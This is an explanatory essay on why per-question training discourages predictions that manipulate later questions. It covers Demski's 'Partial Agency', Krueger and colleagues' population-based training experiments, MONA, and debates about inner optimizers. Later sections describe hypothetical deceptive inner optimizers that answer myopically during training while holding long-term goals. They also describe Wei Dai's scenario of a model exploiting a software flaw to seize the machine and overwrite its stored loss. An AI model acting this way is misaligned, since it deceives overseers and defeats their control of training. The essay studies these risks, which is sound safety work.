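### Why per-question training doesn't reward manipulation

If a belief doesn't match the world, we could change either the belief or the world. In *Partial Agency*, Demski asks how training for accuracy adjusts only the beliefs. He answers that supervised training scores each prediction by its own result and gives it no credit for making later ones easier.

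Suppose a network can answer one question slightly worse in a way that makes the next question much easier:

| | Loss on question 1 | Loss on question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Manipulate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let m be the strength of the manipulation, from 0 to 1, and suppose it depends on a weight that affects only the first answer. The loss is 0.5 + 0.1m on question 1 and 1.2 − m on question 2. After question 1, the slope with respect to m is 0.1, so gradient descent reduces m. After question 2, the slope is zero, because the update treats the question as fixed and m doesn't affect how the network answers it. Repeated updates therefore remove the manipulation. If training instead minimized the total loss, including the first answer's effect on the second question, the slope would be 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and training would strengthen the manipulation.

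The 1.0 saved on question 2 strengthens whichever parts of the network answer the easier question well. Demski compares these parts to parasites, since they benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for it. The manipulation could still survive if the same parts both cause and exploit it, but he considers that situation fragile.

Shah suggested in the comments that this happens because training treats its examples as independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction has the same property without assuming independence. Suppose one program loses 0.1 nats each time it manipulates, and another makes the same predictions except that it never takes that loss. Both benefit from the easier questions that the manipulation produces. After 50 manipulations, the manipulator's weight relative to the other program has fallen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it soon has too little weight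 to affect the forecast.

Demski's argument covers only a forecast's effects on *later* questions. A forecast can still affect its own outcome, as the bank-run forecast does. The argument also assumes that nothing selects predictors by their total score.

### Adding an outer selection loop

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause it is hidden if the system could improve its score that way but training doesn't teach it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests what happens when something does teach the system to cause such a shift.

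In the simplest test, the learner consists only of two adjustable numbers, which are its predictions for two random numbers. Both random numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

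With ordinary gradient descent, the learner almost never took advantage of this. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to make the false prediction. The loss function was the same, and each learner still trained by gradient descent on its current error, but the replacement step kept learners that had benefited from their own earlier manipulation. Each learner consisted of two stored predictions, which can't search or represent a goal, so the steering came entirely from outside the learner.

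In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round but raised it by 1 in the next. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected. It defected under ordinary training but often cooperated when they added the outer loop.

Selecting more often made this more common. The agents sometimes cooperated even when each selection was based on a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploited a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time and is now collecting the benefit. In support, they found that agents trained with another learning method, Q-learning, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

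Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners among copies of the environment, so that another learner (a "parasite," in Demski's terms) gets the benefit of each manipulation. Swapping reduced manipulation to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where a small network predicted which articles users would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The service therefore changed its audience under any kind of training. Adding the outer loop made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping may have failed because the copies of the audience became too different for the best predictions for one to suit another.

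Real developers can create a similar loop without intending to. If a company tests several versions of a news service for a month and keeps the one with the most accurate predictions, it may select the one that made its audience most predictable. The company may also misjudge what it has learned. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

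*MONA* (2025) applies myopic training, which credits each output only with its own score, to agents. It trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, but only ones the overseer recognizes as useful. Training therefore gives it no incentive to learn a multi-step strategy that cheats the reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand. The agent can still cheat in a single step, but *MONA* treats that as an easier problem.

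### Why this doesn't rule out inner optimizers

It would be tempting to conclude that per-question training also prevents inner optimizers. Demski gives two reasons why it doesn't.

The first is that an inner optimizer could produce both the manipulation and the later success. The parasite argument assumes that many parts of the network can exploit an easier question. But if a single planner arranged the manipulation, few other parts may have the information needed to take advantage of it. Suppose that in the example above, strengthening the planner also improves the network's answer to the easier question by 0.3. The per-question slopes then sum to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so training strengthens the planner and the manipulation along with it. This can happen only if answers affect later training questions, which they don't when a language model trains on text collected beforehand.

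Demski's second reason applies even to fixed text. An inner optimizer with long-term goals might give myopic answers throughout training, so that only inductive bias favors or disfavors it. Hubinger thought the algorithm with the wider goal might often be simpler. Demski accepted this, but argued that if training really penalizes manipulation, it will eventually remove manipulators, however common they are at the start. This argument applies only to optimizers that manipulate during training.

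In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai pointed out another gap. Even if a model never manipulates future questions, it could manipulate the score for the current one. Training might produce an inner optimizer whose objective is a low number in the memory that stores its loss. For a long time, the best way to achieve that would be to answer accurately. But once the optimizer could model the computer well enough, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers, take control of the machine and overwrite the number.

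Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said he would be very surprised if it happened. He expects inner objectives to be simple, quick to evaluate and easy to define in terms of a system's inputs, like the human aversion to pain. Caring about a particular memory location would be more like caring about the spread of DNA, because the system would need a detailed model of the computer. He made an exception for deceptive systems, which might tamper with the loss for other reasons.

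Dai replied that a simpler objective wouldn't score as well if the training questions were varied enough. He suggested that with enough computing power and further training, the process would eventually find a system whose objective is the stored loss, though something else, such as a deceptive inner optimizer, might well appear first.

Another commenter described how the goal might change after training. A system whose goal is to give accurate answers could learn that the accurate answer always matches the one stored in a certain memory location, and its goal could gradually become matching the stored answer instead. The stored answers might even fit the training signal better than accurate ones, because some of the labels are wrong.

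Hubinger's reply gives good reason to think such a goal is unlikely to appear early in training, when a network knows little about computers. The reply is weaker for a large language model, which needs detailed knowledge of computers to predict text about them, so a goal that refers to its own stored loss may add little complexity. But a model could use that knowledge without basing any goal on it. When labels are wrong, training rewards a model for predicting what the label will be, and the model can do that without having a goal of changing it. Dai's scenario therefore shows that a model with a dangerous goal could still give accurate answers in training, but it gives little indication of how likely training is to produce such a goal.

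### Four combinations

Like the outer objective and inner optimization, steering and inner optimization can occur together or separately:

| | Inner optimizer | No inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Steers events** | A forecaster that compares possible forecasts and publishes 16.5% because it expects the best score | The retrained bank-run forecast, or Krueger and colleagues' two-number learner |
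| **Doesn't steer events** | A chess predictor that searches for good moves but whose output nobody uses | A regression line that predicts tomorrow's temperature |

The upper-left and lower-left examples are hypothetical. The upper-left forecaster would be the most worrying, since it could look for new ways to influence events when circumstances change. The bank-run forecaster can only follow the frequencies it receives, but its forecast could still do serious damage if enough people believed it.

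A predictor can also move between the rows while its weights stay the same, as the chess predictor does once someone plays its moves. If the newspaper keeps its forecasts secret, p no longer affects the banks, and the same retraining procedure only measures how often bank runs happen.
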